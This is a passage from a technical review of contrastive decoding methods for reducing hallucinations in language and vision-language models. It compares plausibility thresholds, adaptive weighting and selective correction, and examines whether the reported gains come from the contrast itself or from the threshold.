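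The theorem guarantees that every token that passes occurs in real text, but the cut-off may remove many others that do too. If the model assigns a bad token a higher probability than a good one, any threshold that keeps the good token also keeps the bad one.

Finlayson and Koller found such reversals in GPT-2's predictions after the word "Taylor". The fragment "Sw" has a probability of 0.22 per cent, higher than "will" (0.19) or "Hanson" (0.17), though both are better continuations. They suspect that "Sw" gets its probability from its similarity to "Swift", the most likely token at 43 per cent. An adaptive threshold of 0.1 would remove every token below 4.3 per cent here, including all three of these and "is", at 2.1 per cent.

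One reason for such reversals is the "softmax bottleneck". GPT-2 XL has to produce more than 50,000 logits from only 1,600 internal numbers, so it can't set each logit independently. Raising the logit for "Swift" tends to raise the logits for tokens that the model represents in a similar way. Finlayson and Koller use this limitation to look for tokens that may have received their probability by accident. They reject a token if some distribution that gives it zero probability is compatible with the model's output, both in the directions that the output layer can express and in the size of error they allow.

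This test can reject a token while keeping a less probable one. In a toy model with three tokens at 33, 50 and 17 per cent, it rejects the 33 per cent token and keeps the 17 per cent one. In a pilot on GPT-2, human judges preferred the resulting text to that of η-sampling by 43 per cent to 38, with the rest tied, and by 48 to 47 at a stricter setting. No method was consistently best on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text.

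A method that better identifies which tokens belong in text still doesn't identify which are true. After a prompt that lists several capitals and ends "The capital of Ghana is", GPT-2 assigns a 99 per cent probability to "Acc", the start of "Accra". Finlayson and Koller's method also keeps "Kum", probably the start of "Kumasi", another Ghanaian city. Threshold rules remove "Kum", which is the correct result for this question.

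### Changing the threshold or the weights

The simplest repair would be a soft penalty, which lowers a candidate's score in proportion to how far it falls below the threshold instead of removing it. In the Washington example, if the penalty subtracts ten points from the log ratio for each logit of shortfall, "Olympia" wins when β is between about 0.063 and 0.085. This range is higher than the earlier one, 0.051 to 0.071, but only about as wide, because the penalty still depends on the expert's logits to separate "Olympia" from nonsense.

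Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CODE*, change β at every step instead. Their method is for models that read images. The expert sees the image, and the amateur sees only the model's own written description of it, which leaves things out and sometimes invents them. They argue that a fixed threshold can remove correct tokens too early, and they set it by how much the two predictions differ:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i + q_i)\log_2\left(|p_i - q_i|^k + 1\right), \qquad \beta_t = D, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - D$$

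Here $p$ is the prediction from the image, $q$ is the prediction from the description, and $k$ is 0.3. When the predictions agree, β falls towards 0, which lets more tokens into the candidate set, and the contrast strength α rises towards 1. When they differ, the set shrinks and the contrast weakens.

Kim and colleagues want a wider set when the two predictions are similar but uncertain. The formula has no separate term for uncertainty, although two flat predictions will usually differ only slightly, which makes $D$ small. With $k$ at 0.3, however, even small differences have a large effect on β. If two predictions split their probability between the same two tokens and differ by one percentage point on each, β is 0.32.

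The formula makes the problem worse for the confident misconception. The Washington probabilities give a $D$ of at least 0.46, mainly because the expert and the amateur differ by ten percentage points on "Seattle". This makes the threshold several times stricter than 0.1, so "Olympia" falls below it.

The paper's own example is consistent with this. When asked for the brand of a blueberry yogurt, the model answered "Yoplait" with greedy decoding and the correct "Fage" with CODE.

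| Token | Logit from the image | Logit from the description | Logit with CODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoplait | 15.34 | 15.27 | 15.39 |
| Fage | 15.02 | 13.02 | 16.66 |

"Fage" trailed by only 0.32 logits, so it would have easily passed a fixed threshold of 0.1. In the published logits, "Fage" gained 1.64 from a gap of 2.00, which makes α about 0.82 and β about 0.18. The same calculation for the rest of the sentence gives values of β from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so in this example a rule meant to let in more candidates was mostly stricter than the fixed one it replaced.

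That may explain its results on MMVP, a test of pairs of similar images in which the model must get both right. The table shows the percentage of correct pairs for three models. Every row but the first uses the same description-based amateur.

| Setting | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | InternVL 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 30.7 | 40.7 | 48.0 |
| Fixed α = 1 and β = 0.1 | 28.7 | 32.7 | 45.3 |
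| Adaptive β only | 32.0 | 41.3 | 48.0 |
| Adaptive α only | 29.3 | 37.3 | 48.7 |
| Both adaptive | 34.0 | 42.7 | 51.3 |

The fixed settings did worse than greedy decoding on all three models. Making β adaptive brought the scores back to about the greedy level, as one would expect if the new threshold often left only the top token. Kim and colleagues don't report how many candidates passed the threshold, so we can't tell from their results whether any improvement came from correct tokens that a fixed threshold would have removed.

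Other methods leave the candidate set alone and adjust how much each prediction counts. Lee, Park and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Contrastive Decoding*, compute a confidence score for the expert and for a base model, which plays the amateur's part. The score combines the size of the current logits with those that each model gave to the tokens already written. The two scores become weights that add up to one, and the combined logit is

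$$2\,w_{\text{exp}}\,\ell_{\text{exp}}(x) - w_{\text{base}}\,\ell_{\text{base}}(x)$$

This formula does not remove any candidates. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Llama 3.2 3B alone ranked a true answer first for 36.8 per cent of the questions. Contrasting it with the 1B model raised this to 44.4 per cent with fixed weights and 50.1 per cent with changing weights. With two older Llama 2 chat models, of 13 and 7 billion parameters, the method scored 38.0 per cent, barely above the 37.8 per cent that the larger model scored alone.

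Multiple-choice scores are weak evidence about whether the threshold is dispensable, because the test supplies the answers and a nonsense token cannot win. With equal weights, the formula ranks candidates exactly as the earlier rule does at α = 1, where the nonsense token beats both cities. Giving the expert a weight above about 0.53 would put "Seattle" first again. No pair of weights would put "Olympia" first, because as the base model's weight increases, the nonsense token overtakes "Olympia" long before that weight is large enough to demote "Seattle".

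Sui and colleagues question whether probabilities can measure confidence. A flat distribution may mean that the model lacks information or that several answers are correct, and a sharp one may favor an outdated answer. They use logits instead, because converting logits to probabilities discards their overall level. The logits 10, 8 and 5 give the same probabilities as 82, 80 and 77, but Sui and colleagues interpret the larger numbers as stronger evidence. This is an assumption, since a model's training loss depends on the probabilities, which are the same in both cases.

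They use the estimate to weigh a prediction made with a retrieved document against one made without it:

$$\ell(x) = \ell_{\text{without}}(x) + w\,[\ell_{\text{with}}(x) - \ell_{\text{without}}(x)]$$

The weight $w$ rises when the prediction with the document is less uncertain than the one without it. On four sets of factual questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 47.3 per cent exact answers with the document and greedy decoding. Shi and colleagues' context-aware decoding, with α fixed at 1, lowered this average to 44.7 per cent, while the evidence-based weights raised it to 51.9 per cent.

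Because $w$ lies between 0 and 1, the formula blends the two predictions, whereas the earlier rules push the result beyond the expert's prediction. If both predictions rank a nonsense token below a sensible one, the blend does too, so the method has less need for a threshold. For the same reason, it can't correct the error that contrastive decoding was meant to fix, where both predictions rank "Seattle" above "Olympia".

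## Applying suppression to some tokens and not others

A correction applied at every step also changes words that were never at risk of being false. The adaptive plausibility threshold protects a token only when the model is nearly certain of it. When several candidates pass the threshold, the subtraction reorders them all, including articles, prepositions and adjectives. Several methods therefore correct only some steps, or correct some more strongly than others. They differ mainly in the signal that triggers the correction.

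### What happens to the other words

Chen and colleagues, who built the CONCOR benchmark, measured this side effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as input. The model described 500 photographs, once with ordinary sampling and once with each of five contrastive methods. All five methods raised the number of descriptive words (adjectives, adverbs, numerals and spatial expressions such as "next to") per 100 words.

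To test whether such words affect later errors, the researchers took 120 photographs for which the model's first sentence named no absent object. After that sentence they inserted either a neutral passage or one that called the scene "bright, colorful, clear, vivid, and richly detailed" and listed four colors but named no new objects. The model continued each version with ordinary sampling, and the researchers cut the two continuations for each photograph to the same length.

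| | After the neutral passage | After the descriptive passage |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that name an absent object | 24 of 120 (20.00%) | 38 of 120 (31.67%) |
| Absent objects among all objects named | 32 of 135 (23.70%) | 47 of 195 (24.10%) |

After the descriptive passage, the model named 44 per cent more objects, but the share that were wrong stayed about the same. The extra adjectives gave the model more chances to make a mistake.

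The effect is probably smaller in real output, which seldom contains so many adjectives so close together. The neutral passage also mentions adding no "specific details", which may have discouraged the model from naming objects at all. In a second experiment, ordinary decoding continued from openings that the contrastive methods had produced. The hallucination rate rose from 21.26 per cent, when ordinary decoding continued from its own text, to between 22.45 and 23.28 per cent, depending on the method. This increase of one or two points is small, and it can't be attributed to descriptive words alone, because the openings also differed in the objects they named.

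The largest increase came from AvisC, whose amateur receives only the parts of the image that get unusually high attention. AvisC had the strongest corrections in CONCOR's direct test of competing object names. Yet on another benchmark, AMBER, 48.0 per cent of its full descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 46.4 per cent with ordinary sampling. So a method that chooses well between two nouns can still lose that advantage through its effects on the rest of the text.

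### Selecting by word class

The most literal way to choose where to apply suppression is with a part-of-speech tagger. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Summary-Guided Decoding* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2024) first compares LLaVA-1.5-7B's predictions with and without the image across 5,000 descriptions to find which words depend on it. The predictions differed most for classes such as proper names and adjectives and were nearly the same for auxiliaries such as "are". Even for nouns, the difference shrank as the description grew longer, because the model increasingly continued its own text and attended less to the image.

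Their remedy shortens that text:

1. After each sentence, the model (or a small summarizer trained for the job) condenses everything written so far.
2. For the next sentence, the model can make a prediction from the image and the summary as well as the usual one from the image and the full text.
3. Where the next word is a noun, proper name, adjective or numeral, the method uses the prediction based on the summary. Everywhere else it keeps the usual one.

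This method gives the cleanest comparison between selective and uniform correction, although it isn't contrastive because it doesn't subtract anything. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 200 images. GPT-4o rated text quality from 1 to 5.

| Where the summary is used | Captions with an absent object | Share of real objects named | Text quality | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (greedy decoding) | 51.5% | 79.1% | 4.90 | 61.9% |
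| At every word | 39.0% | 75.8% | 4.06 | 52.7% |
| At the four word classes | 43.0% | 79.1% | 4.84 | 60.6% |

Applying suppression to all tokens removed more hallucinations, but the text became repetitive and left out some real objects. Applying it selectively kept about two thirds of the reduction with almost no loss of quality.

The metric in the second column counts only objects, which suits a method that corrects nouns. When GPT-4 judged whole sentences, including attributes and relations between objects, the share of sentences with a hallucination fell only from 43.3 to 40.8 per cent. The method doesn't change prepositions or particles, so it can't directly correct a false "under" or a missing "not". Min and colleagues regard tagging as a rough way to separate the two kinds of token.

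### Selecting by how predictions differ

In *IBD*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2024) do not use the tagger. They also reverse the usual contrast, with the ordinary model as the amateur and a copy that attends more to the image as the expert. To make this copy, they add 2 to every attention score for a part of the image, which multiplies its weight by about 7.4 before rescaling. In their example, a model has written "a laptop, a monitor, and a" and is about to add "keyboard", although the photograph shows none. The image-biased copy raises the correct word, "plant", the most.

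They then tested where this contrast is reliable. Using human captions whose words ChatGPT had sorted into content and function words, they checked how often the caption's own word had the highest contrast of all the candidates. This was true for 70 to 79 per cent of content words, depending on the model, but only 18 to 25 per cent of function words. The image gives little information about whether "the" or "a" should come next, so the contrast mostly amplifies noise there. This is the most direct evidence that a uniform correction harms grammatical words.

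In LLaVA-1.5, the caption's word was also more likely to have the highest contrast when the two predictions differed more. It had the highest contrast at 9 per cent of the steps where the predictions were most alike and at 86 per cent of those where they differed most.

Both findings went into the scoring rule:

$$s(x) = \ell(x) + \alpha I\,[\ell_{\text{img}}(x) - \ell(x)], \qquad I = \min(I_{\text{sim}}, I_{\text{con}})$$

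Here $\ell$ is the ordinary logit and $\ell_{\text{img}}$ the image-biased one. $I_{\text{sim}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions. $I_{\text{con}}$ is the divergence between the ordinary model's final prediction and the one at its 24th layer, which stands in for word class because predictions of function words tend to settle in earlier layers. The correction is therefore strong only if both the image and the upper layers change the prediction. α is set at 15,000, but the divergences are tiny, and one of 0.0001 gives a strength of 1.5.

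The table gives the percentage of captions that name an absent object.

| Setting | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 30.0 | 24.2 | 20.6 | 22.0 |
| Contrast without adjustment | 19.5 | 23.3 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| Adjusted by $I_{\text{sim}}$ only | 18.3 | 22.5 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| Adjusted by $I_{\text{con}}$ only | 15.7 | 21.8 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| $I_{\text{sim}}$ with a part-of-speech tagger | 16.7 | 21.8 | 14.5 | 15.7 |
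| Both indicators | 15.0 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 13.2 |

The difference between greedy decoding and the second row overstates the effect of decoding, because the researchers also tuned a short learned prompt on captions from COCO, the image collection they tested on. Comparisons among the other rows are fairer, and they show that the adjustment clearly helps. The adjustment also has some of the same effect as the threshold, since removing the threshold from the full method worsens the results by at most a point.

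The depth signal works better than the tagger. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to word pieces, since a tagger may label "on" a preposition when it is the start of "onion". But the signal may be absent in newer models, where intermediate predictions often don't resemble the final one until near the last layer. For text quality, they report GPT-4V's ratings of detail, which don't measure fluency. LLaVA-1.5's descriptions scored 5.5 out of 10 with their method and 5.2 with beam search, which keeps several partial texts and picks the most probable.

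*Mixture of Decoding* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a hard switch. It keeps the fifth of the image that receives the most attention, blanks out the rest, and predicts the next token again. If the two predictions diverge by more than 0.05, it subtracts the second from the first, on the assumption that the model attended to the wrong part of the image. Otherwise it adds four times the second to the first.

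On the image benchmark POPE, this method beat the next best by up to 3.1 points of accuracy. Some of that gain may come from a lower effective sampling temperature rather than from attention. When the two predictions are identical, the sum multiplies every logit by five, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.2. The baseline sampled from the unaltered distribution, so the method was closer to greedy decoding than the baseline at the steps it supposedly left uncorrected.

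### Sorting the prompt instead of the answer

LayerCake, the method of Wu and colleagues, also separates token types, but they are the types of the tokens the model reads. It builds two amateurs from the same model. One can't attend to punctuation in layers 0 to 4 when a token's attention there exceeds a set limit. The other can't attend to conceptual tokens such as "sport" and "Japan" in layers 5 to 16, once they receive enough attention in total. The score is

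$$s(x) = (1+\alpha)\log p(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log p_{\text{punct}}(x) + \log p_{\text{concept}}(x)\right]$$

The subtracted part always has a total weight of 1, so here a larger α makes the contrast relatively weaker, the opposite of its effect in most other methods. The correction applies to every token of the answer, "the" as well as "Baseball".

Swapping which layers are paired with which token types shows how much the pairing matters. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, LLaMA 2-7B with greedy decoding ranked a true answer first for 34.2 per cent of questions.

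| Layers where attention is blocked | Conceptual tokens | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 31.0% | 36.2% |
| 5 to 16 | 37.7% | 32.3% |
| 17 to 27 | 29.5% | 24.2% |
| 28 to 31 | 29.2% | 25.8% |
| All | 33.7% | 29.8% |

Only two of the ten combinations beat greedy decoding, and they are the two that the researchers chose. They chose them after analysing attention on the same benchmark, so the results may overstate the benefit of their choice. Combining the two amateurs added little. The full method scored 37.7 per cent, the same as the conceptual amateur alone. It beat that amateur by 3.9 and 0.9 points on the two other TruthfulQA scores, but on the first of these the punctuation amateur alone did just as well (66.9 against 66.7).

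The gains extended to other tests. LLaMA 2-7B rose from 41.1 to 51.1 per cent on TriviaQA and from 61.0 to 62.5 on StrategyQA. Continuing to sort tokens as the model wrote them also helped. When the method blocked conceptual tokens in the answer so far as well as in the question, a TruthfulQA score that weighs all the true answers against the false ones rose from 57.0 to 62.9.

Wu and colleagues infer from the method's results on HellaSwag that it leaves fluency intact. In HellaSwag, the model picks the best ending for a passage from options it didn't write, so the results are weak evidence about how the model itself writes.

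### Position in the text

Some methods vary the correction with position in the text. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) introduced factual-nucleus sampling, which tightens nucleus truncation as a sentence proceeds. The paper reports better factuality but also a trade-off with diversity. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) ran the method for comparison, with p starting at 0.9 and never falling below 0.7.

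Like any truncation, this can't change the order of the candidates, so when the most probable token is false, tightening the cutoff makes that token more likely to be sampled.

M3ID, a contrastive method for models that read images, subtracts a prediction made without the image, and does so more strongly as the text grows. This makes sense if models rely less on the image as they generate more text. Min and colleagues compared M3ID with other methods at fixed lengths, again using LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first and third numeric columns give the percentage of captions that mention an object absent from the image.

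| Method | Absent object, 64 tokens | Quality, 64 tokens | Absent object, 256 tokens | Quality, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 27.0 | 4.97 | 67.5 | 4.46 |
| Noised-image contrast | 24.0 | 4.93 | 82.5 | 4.53 |
| M3ID | 20.5 | 4.85 | 62.0 | 2.39 |
| Summary-guided | 22.5 | 4.93 | 54.0 | 3.75 |

M3ID was the best method at 64 tokens, but at 256 its growing correction ruined the prose. The noised-image contrast, which has a constant strength, produced good prose but more invented objects than greedy decoding. Over a long description, the predictions from the clear and the noised image both drift toward what the model would write with no image, so subtracting one from the other gives little useful information. This agrees with Zhu's team's finding that the contrast is least reliable where the two predictions are nearly alike.

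Summary-guided decoding held up best, though its quality score also dropped well below greedy decoding's at this length. Its earlier near-perfect score came from descriptions that the model could end at any point.

Position can also determine which earlier predictions a method uses. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Decoding*, noticed that a model about to choose between options A to D may already favor the right one while it writes "The answer is". In their example, the wrong option overtakes the right one only at the colon. They mix the logits from a stable stretch of earlier steps into the current ones and report that accuracy rose by an average of 7.84 per cent across three models. They apply this correction at every step and select only which earlier steps it draws on. This complicates any scheme based on token types, because here the evidence about a content token comes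 from predictions made at function tokens and punctuation.

### When the prompt and the model's memory disagree

With a document in the prompt, the natural trigger is conflict between the document and what the model remembers. Shi and colleagues' context-aware decoding subtracts the prediction made without the document, at a fixed strength. *AdaCAD* (2024) sets the strength at each step to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the document:

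$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{without}}, p_{\text{with}})$$

If the document does not change the model's predictions, α is zero and decoding proceeds as usual. When Llama3-70B wrote summaries, the divergence was low during the first steps, where models tend to produce generic opening phrases, and then rose.

Some examples from earlier sections show what this rule can and can't repair (the divergences use natural logarithms).

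| Case | Leading token with the document | α needed to correct it | α under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article moves "Olympia" to 90% | Olympia (supported) | none | 0.19 |
| Text says France's official language is English | French (remembered) | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Article leaves "Seattle" at 48% and "Olympia" at 45% | Seattle (remembered) | 0.15 | about 0.01 |

The rule fixes the French case, where the document shifted the model's predictions a long way but not quite far enough. It fails in the last case because the article barely changed the predictions, so the divergence is small. It applies the strongest correction to the first case, which didn't need one. The divergence therefore measures how much the document has already changed the model's predictions, not how much its influence needs to be strengthened.

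*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes a successor, CoCoA, that combines three signals: a different divergence that is sensitive to improbable tokens, the change in entropy when the document is added, and whether one token is clearly the most probable with the document present. Together, these could distinguish a document that leads the model to a clear prediction from one that only makes its prediction less certain.

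Researchers disagree about whether to strengthen or weaken the contrast when predictions differ. *AdaCAD* and image-biased decoding strengthen it, while CODE, a method from Kim and colleagues that uses the model's own description of an image as the amateur, weakens it. Results from Zhu's team support strengthening it, at least for contrasts between more and less attention to an image.

A harder problem is that methods meant to bring out facts learned in training can override the prompt. Suppose a document says Washington's capital has moved to Spokane, and the user wants an answer based on that document. The logits below are invented.

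| Candidate | Full model, with document | Early layer, with document | Full model, no document | Score after subtracting the early layer | Score after subtracting the no-document prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spokane | 3.0 | 2.8 | −1.0 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| Olympia | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Both scores use α = 1. DoLa-style contrast favors tokens whose probability rises in the upper layers. If the model copies "Spokane" from the document in earlier layers and recalls "Olympia" in later ones, the subtraction promotes "Olympia" over "Spokane", the answer that the user asked for. Context-aware decoding instead promotes "Spokane" over "Olympia".

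*Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) found this drawback in practice. Popular methods for improving factuality gave unstable gains on factual questions and made models substantially less likely to adopt changed facts in tests of knowledge editing. The paper traces this decline to changes in the models' logits and internal states, and concludes that factual accuracy and faithfulness to the context should be balanced.

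The opposite failure occurs with images. Zhu and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo playing table tennis and asked whether he was a professional table tennis player, and it answered yes. When they cropped out the racket, the model correctly identified him as a professional soccer player. A method that strengthens the image's influence would make the wrong answer more likely. Zhu and colleagues consider such errors rare in standard tests, whose questions are mostly about what is visible.

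Word class doesn't help decide which tokens to suppress. "Spokane" and "Olympia" are both place names and compete for the same position, so a tagger would treat them alike. The decision depends on which source supports each token and which source should be relied on for the task. A decoding rule can't determine the second from the two predictions alone.

### Word class or uncertainty

An experiment to isolate the value of token types would hold constant the number of corrected steps and the strength of the correction, and change only how the method picks the steps. It could pick them by word class, at random, or by the entropy of the prediction. None of the comparisons above does this.

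The results from Min and colleagues come closest on the answer side. Correcting every word cut the share of captions with absent objects by 12.5 points and lowered text quality by 0.84. Correcting only four word classes cut the share by 8.5 points and lowered quality by 0.06. Suppose that the benefit and the damage both grew in proportion to the number of words corrected, whichever words they were. A random selection would then have to cover 68 per cent of the words to get the 8.5-point reduction, but could cover only 7 per cent to limit the loss in quality to 0.06. No random selection would match both results, so the four word classes do seem to be better places to intervene than random ones. However, the damage may not grow in proportion. Text may stay good with many altered words and then suddenly turn repetitive, in which case correcting a random half might also have preserved its quality.

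Even if that argument holds, it doesn't show that word class is what matters. A model also tends to have several plausible options at nouns, names and numerals, so a rule that corrected only high-entropy steps would pick many of the same words. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* proposes a method with a confidence-based trigger, which scores each step by its top probability and its entropy. But no study in this group has compared such a trigger with a part-of-speech tagger while holding everything else fixed.

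The ablations by Zhu's team suggest that uncertainty is the better guide to which tokens to correct. A measure of how much the upper layers change the prediction matched or beat the tagger in all four models, even without the other indicator. However, the team's rule takes the smaller of two indicators, so removing one can only leave the correction unchanged or make it stronger. The ablations therefore differ in how much correction they apply as well as where they apply it. The depth signal is also graded, whereas a tagger gives an all-or-nothing label, and a graded signal may have an advantage whatever it measures.

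LayerCake's swaps are better controlled, and token type clearly matters in them. Blocking punctuation in the layers suited to conceptual tokens turned a gain into a loss. But the swaps concern the tokens of the prompt and the text so far, so they can guide how to build the amateur, not which words of the answer to correct. Testing whether the tagger chooses words better than chance would take one more row in the summary-guided comparison, with the same number of words drawn at random.

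## Whether the contrast or the threshold produces the gains

Most of the contrastive methods described so far both subtract an amateur model's prediction and drop every candidate that fails the adaptive plausibility threshold. Researchers have often compared these methods with sampling from the model's full distribution, which does neither, so either step could explain a higher score. In studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers have tried to separate the two effects in models that take images as input. They agree that the contrast helps little in visual contrastive decoding, but they disagree about newer methods.

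### How a threshold improves sampled answers

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, give the example of a photograph with no cell phone in it. Asked whether there is one, LLaVA-1.5-7B gives "No" a probability of 91.2 per cent and "Yes" 8.8 per cent. Greedy decoding always answers correctly, while sampling is wrong about 9 times in 100. At β = 0.1 the cut-off is 9.12 per cent. "Yes" falls just below it, so sampling with the threshold is also always correct.

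The threshold helps on average because the model's high-probability answers are usually right. It adds no information about the photograph, so if the model had assigned the same high probability to the wrong answer, the threshold would have made the model give that answer every time.

For a yes-or-no question, the size of the benefit is easy to work out. Suppose a calibrated model gives its preferred answer a probability of $c$. Greedy decoding is then right with probability $c$. Sampling is right if it draws the preferred answer and that answer is right, or draws the other one and that is right, which has a probability of $c^2 + (1-c)^2$. Greedy decoding's advantage is therefore

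$$c - c^2 - (1-c)^2 = (2c-1)(1-c)$$

At $c = 0.95$, greedy decoding is right 95 per cent of the time and sampling 90.5 per cent. A threshold of 0.1 gives sampling the full advantage of greedy decoding when $c$ exceeds about 0.909, and none of it otherwise. A method that samples under a threshold is therefore partly greedy, and comparing it with unrestricted sampling attributes the threshold's effect to the contrast.

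Researchers can get around this by giving the baseline the same threshold, or by comparing greedy decoding with and without the contrast. The threshold alone never changes a greedy choice, so ordinary greedy decoding is the right control in the second case.

### Visual contrastive decoding's own ablation

Visual contrastive decoding subtracts the prediction the model makes when given a noised image. The researchers who introduced it varied β on MME, a broad test of image understanding, with α fixed at 1. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's scores, where higher is better.

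| β | Hallucination tasks | All perception tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 577 | 1,299 |
| 0.01 | 583 | 1,324 |
| 0.1 | 592 | 1,341 |
| 0.2 | 592 | 1,343 |
| 0.5 | 635 | 1,474 |

Ordinary sampling scored 1,279 on the perception tasks. The contrast without a threshold scored only 20 points higher, less than the run-to-run variation of nearly 40 points. Raising β to 0.5 added another 175 points. Changing α had little effect, with scores between 1,313 and 1,341 for values from 0.25 to 1. The researchers concluded that the threshold is critical to reducing hallucinations, but the ablation does not include the threshold without the contrast. In later runs by Yin and colleagues, plain greedy decoding scored 1,475 on the perception tasks, almost exactly the score at β = 0.5. The match may be partly a coincidence, but it would be expected if a high β mainly makes sampling greedy.

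A second ablation tested the contrast with several decoding rules on the random split of POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a named object is in the picture. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in per cent.

| Decoding rule | Without the contrast | With the contrast | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, temperature 1.5 | 79.3 | 87.0 | 7.7 |
| Top-k | 83.0 | 87.5 | 4.5 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 84.9 | 87.8 | 2.9 |
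| Top-k, temperature 0.7 | 85.2 | 87.9 | 2.8 |
| Greedy | 87.1 | 88.5 | 1.4 |

The less random the baseline, the less the contrast appears to add. Greedy decoding without the contrast nearly matches the sampled results with it.

The last 1.4 points of accuracy can't come from the threshold. They come from recognizing more of the objects that are present, which outweighs an increase in hallucinations. POPE asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects, so both error rates can be calculated from the published precision and recall. With the contrast, greedy decoding recognized 84.6 per cent of the objects present, up from 76.3. It also hallucinated more than three times as often, wrongly saying "Yes" to about 7.6 per cent of the absent objects, up from 2.1.

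### A push towards "Yes"

Yin and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains on POPE. The first is that the contrast pushes answers towards "Yes" whatever the image shows, which raises accuracy only if the model was answering "No" too often. The second is the threshold's effect on sampling.

They tested the first with greedy decoding, using questions about two sets of photographs. The correct answer to half the questions is "Yes". In the "adversarial" questions, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those in the picture.

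| LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO random, accuracy | COCO random, "Yes" | GQA adversarial, accuracy | GQA adversarial, "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| With visual contrast | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| With SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% |
| Visual contrast's amateur alone | 76.7% | 28.2% | 71.5% | 41.3% |
| SID's amateur alone | 79.0% | 23.6% | 74.2% | 43.1% |

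Self-introspective decoding (SID) builds its amateur by keeping only the parts of the image that get little attention in the early layers. Both contrasts raised the share of "Yes" answers on both sets, which helped on the first set and hurt on the second.

The last two rows suggest why. The amateurs were supposed to hallucinate objects, but they answered "No" more often than the expert. Noise hides objects, so the amateur misses some that are there, and subtracting its "No" shifts the expert towards "Yes". This conflicts with the premise that the amateur shares the expert's error. In another example, the model wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a photograph. With increasing noise it counted three, two and then none, and with the contrast it still answered four.

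If a push towards "Yes" explains the gains, other ways of pushing the model towards "Yes" should work as well. Yin and colleagues tested two controls that don't use an amateur. One asks the model to answer "Yes" if possible, and the other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. The table gives accuracy on COCO for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. "Popular" questions ask about absent objects that are common across the collection.

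| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |
| Visual contrast | 88.6% | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| SID | 87.9% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Added request | 87.6% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| Close calls changed to "Yes" | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% |

The control, which changes close calls to "Yes", beat both contrasts on all three splits. This doesn't prove that the contrast works the same way, because two methods can reach the same score differently. But the measured rise in "Yes" answers supports the idea, and the control also fails where the contrast fails. On the adversarial GQA questions, the control reduced accuracy from 80.9 to 76.4 per cent.

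On tests where favouring "Yes" gives no such advantage, the contrasts did worse than greedy decoding. Visual contrast lowered the MME perception score from 1,475 to 1,390, and SID lowered it to 1,396. The share of captions that name an object absent from the image rose from 21.6 per cent to 25.4 per cent with visual contrast and 24.9 per cent with SID.

### The threshold without the contrast

For the second explanation, Yin and colleagues switched to sampling and added the threshold alone. They used GQA, where the models' answers were already fairly balanced, with three models and three kinds of question. Averaged over the nine comparisons, the gains over unrestricted sampling were:

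| Method (all with the threshold) | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Threshold alone | 1.4 points |
| Visual contrast | 2.0 points |
| SID | 1.2 points |
| Instruction contrast | 0.9 points |

The threshold alone did better on average than SID and instruction contrast, whose amateur sees the image with a misleading instruction, so there is no sign in the data that the contrast helped in these two methods. The paper's claim that the threshold accounts for "nearly all" the gains is too strong for visual contrast, which beat the threshold alone in all nine comparisons, though by only 0.1 points in three of them. The threshold accounts for about 70 per cent of visual contrast's average gain. The paper's text also puts the threshold's own effect at roughly 2.5 per cent, but the accuracies in its table rise by only 1.2 to 1.6 points.

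In all six comparisons on COCO and a third set of questions, A-OKVQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B got exactly the same accuracy, F1 score and share of "Yes" answers with instruction contrast as with the threshold alone. With random sampling over thousands of questions, even a weak contrast should change a few answers, so either the contrast had almost no effect in these runs or there is an error in the code or the table.

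### Captions, noise and a constant

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the test to free writing and to two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. Each model described 500 photographs in detail. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention an object not in the photograph.

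| Setting | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrast, β = 0.1 | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrast, β = 0.2 | 56.2 | 25.1 | 33.1 |
| SID, β = 0.1 | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
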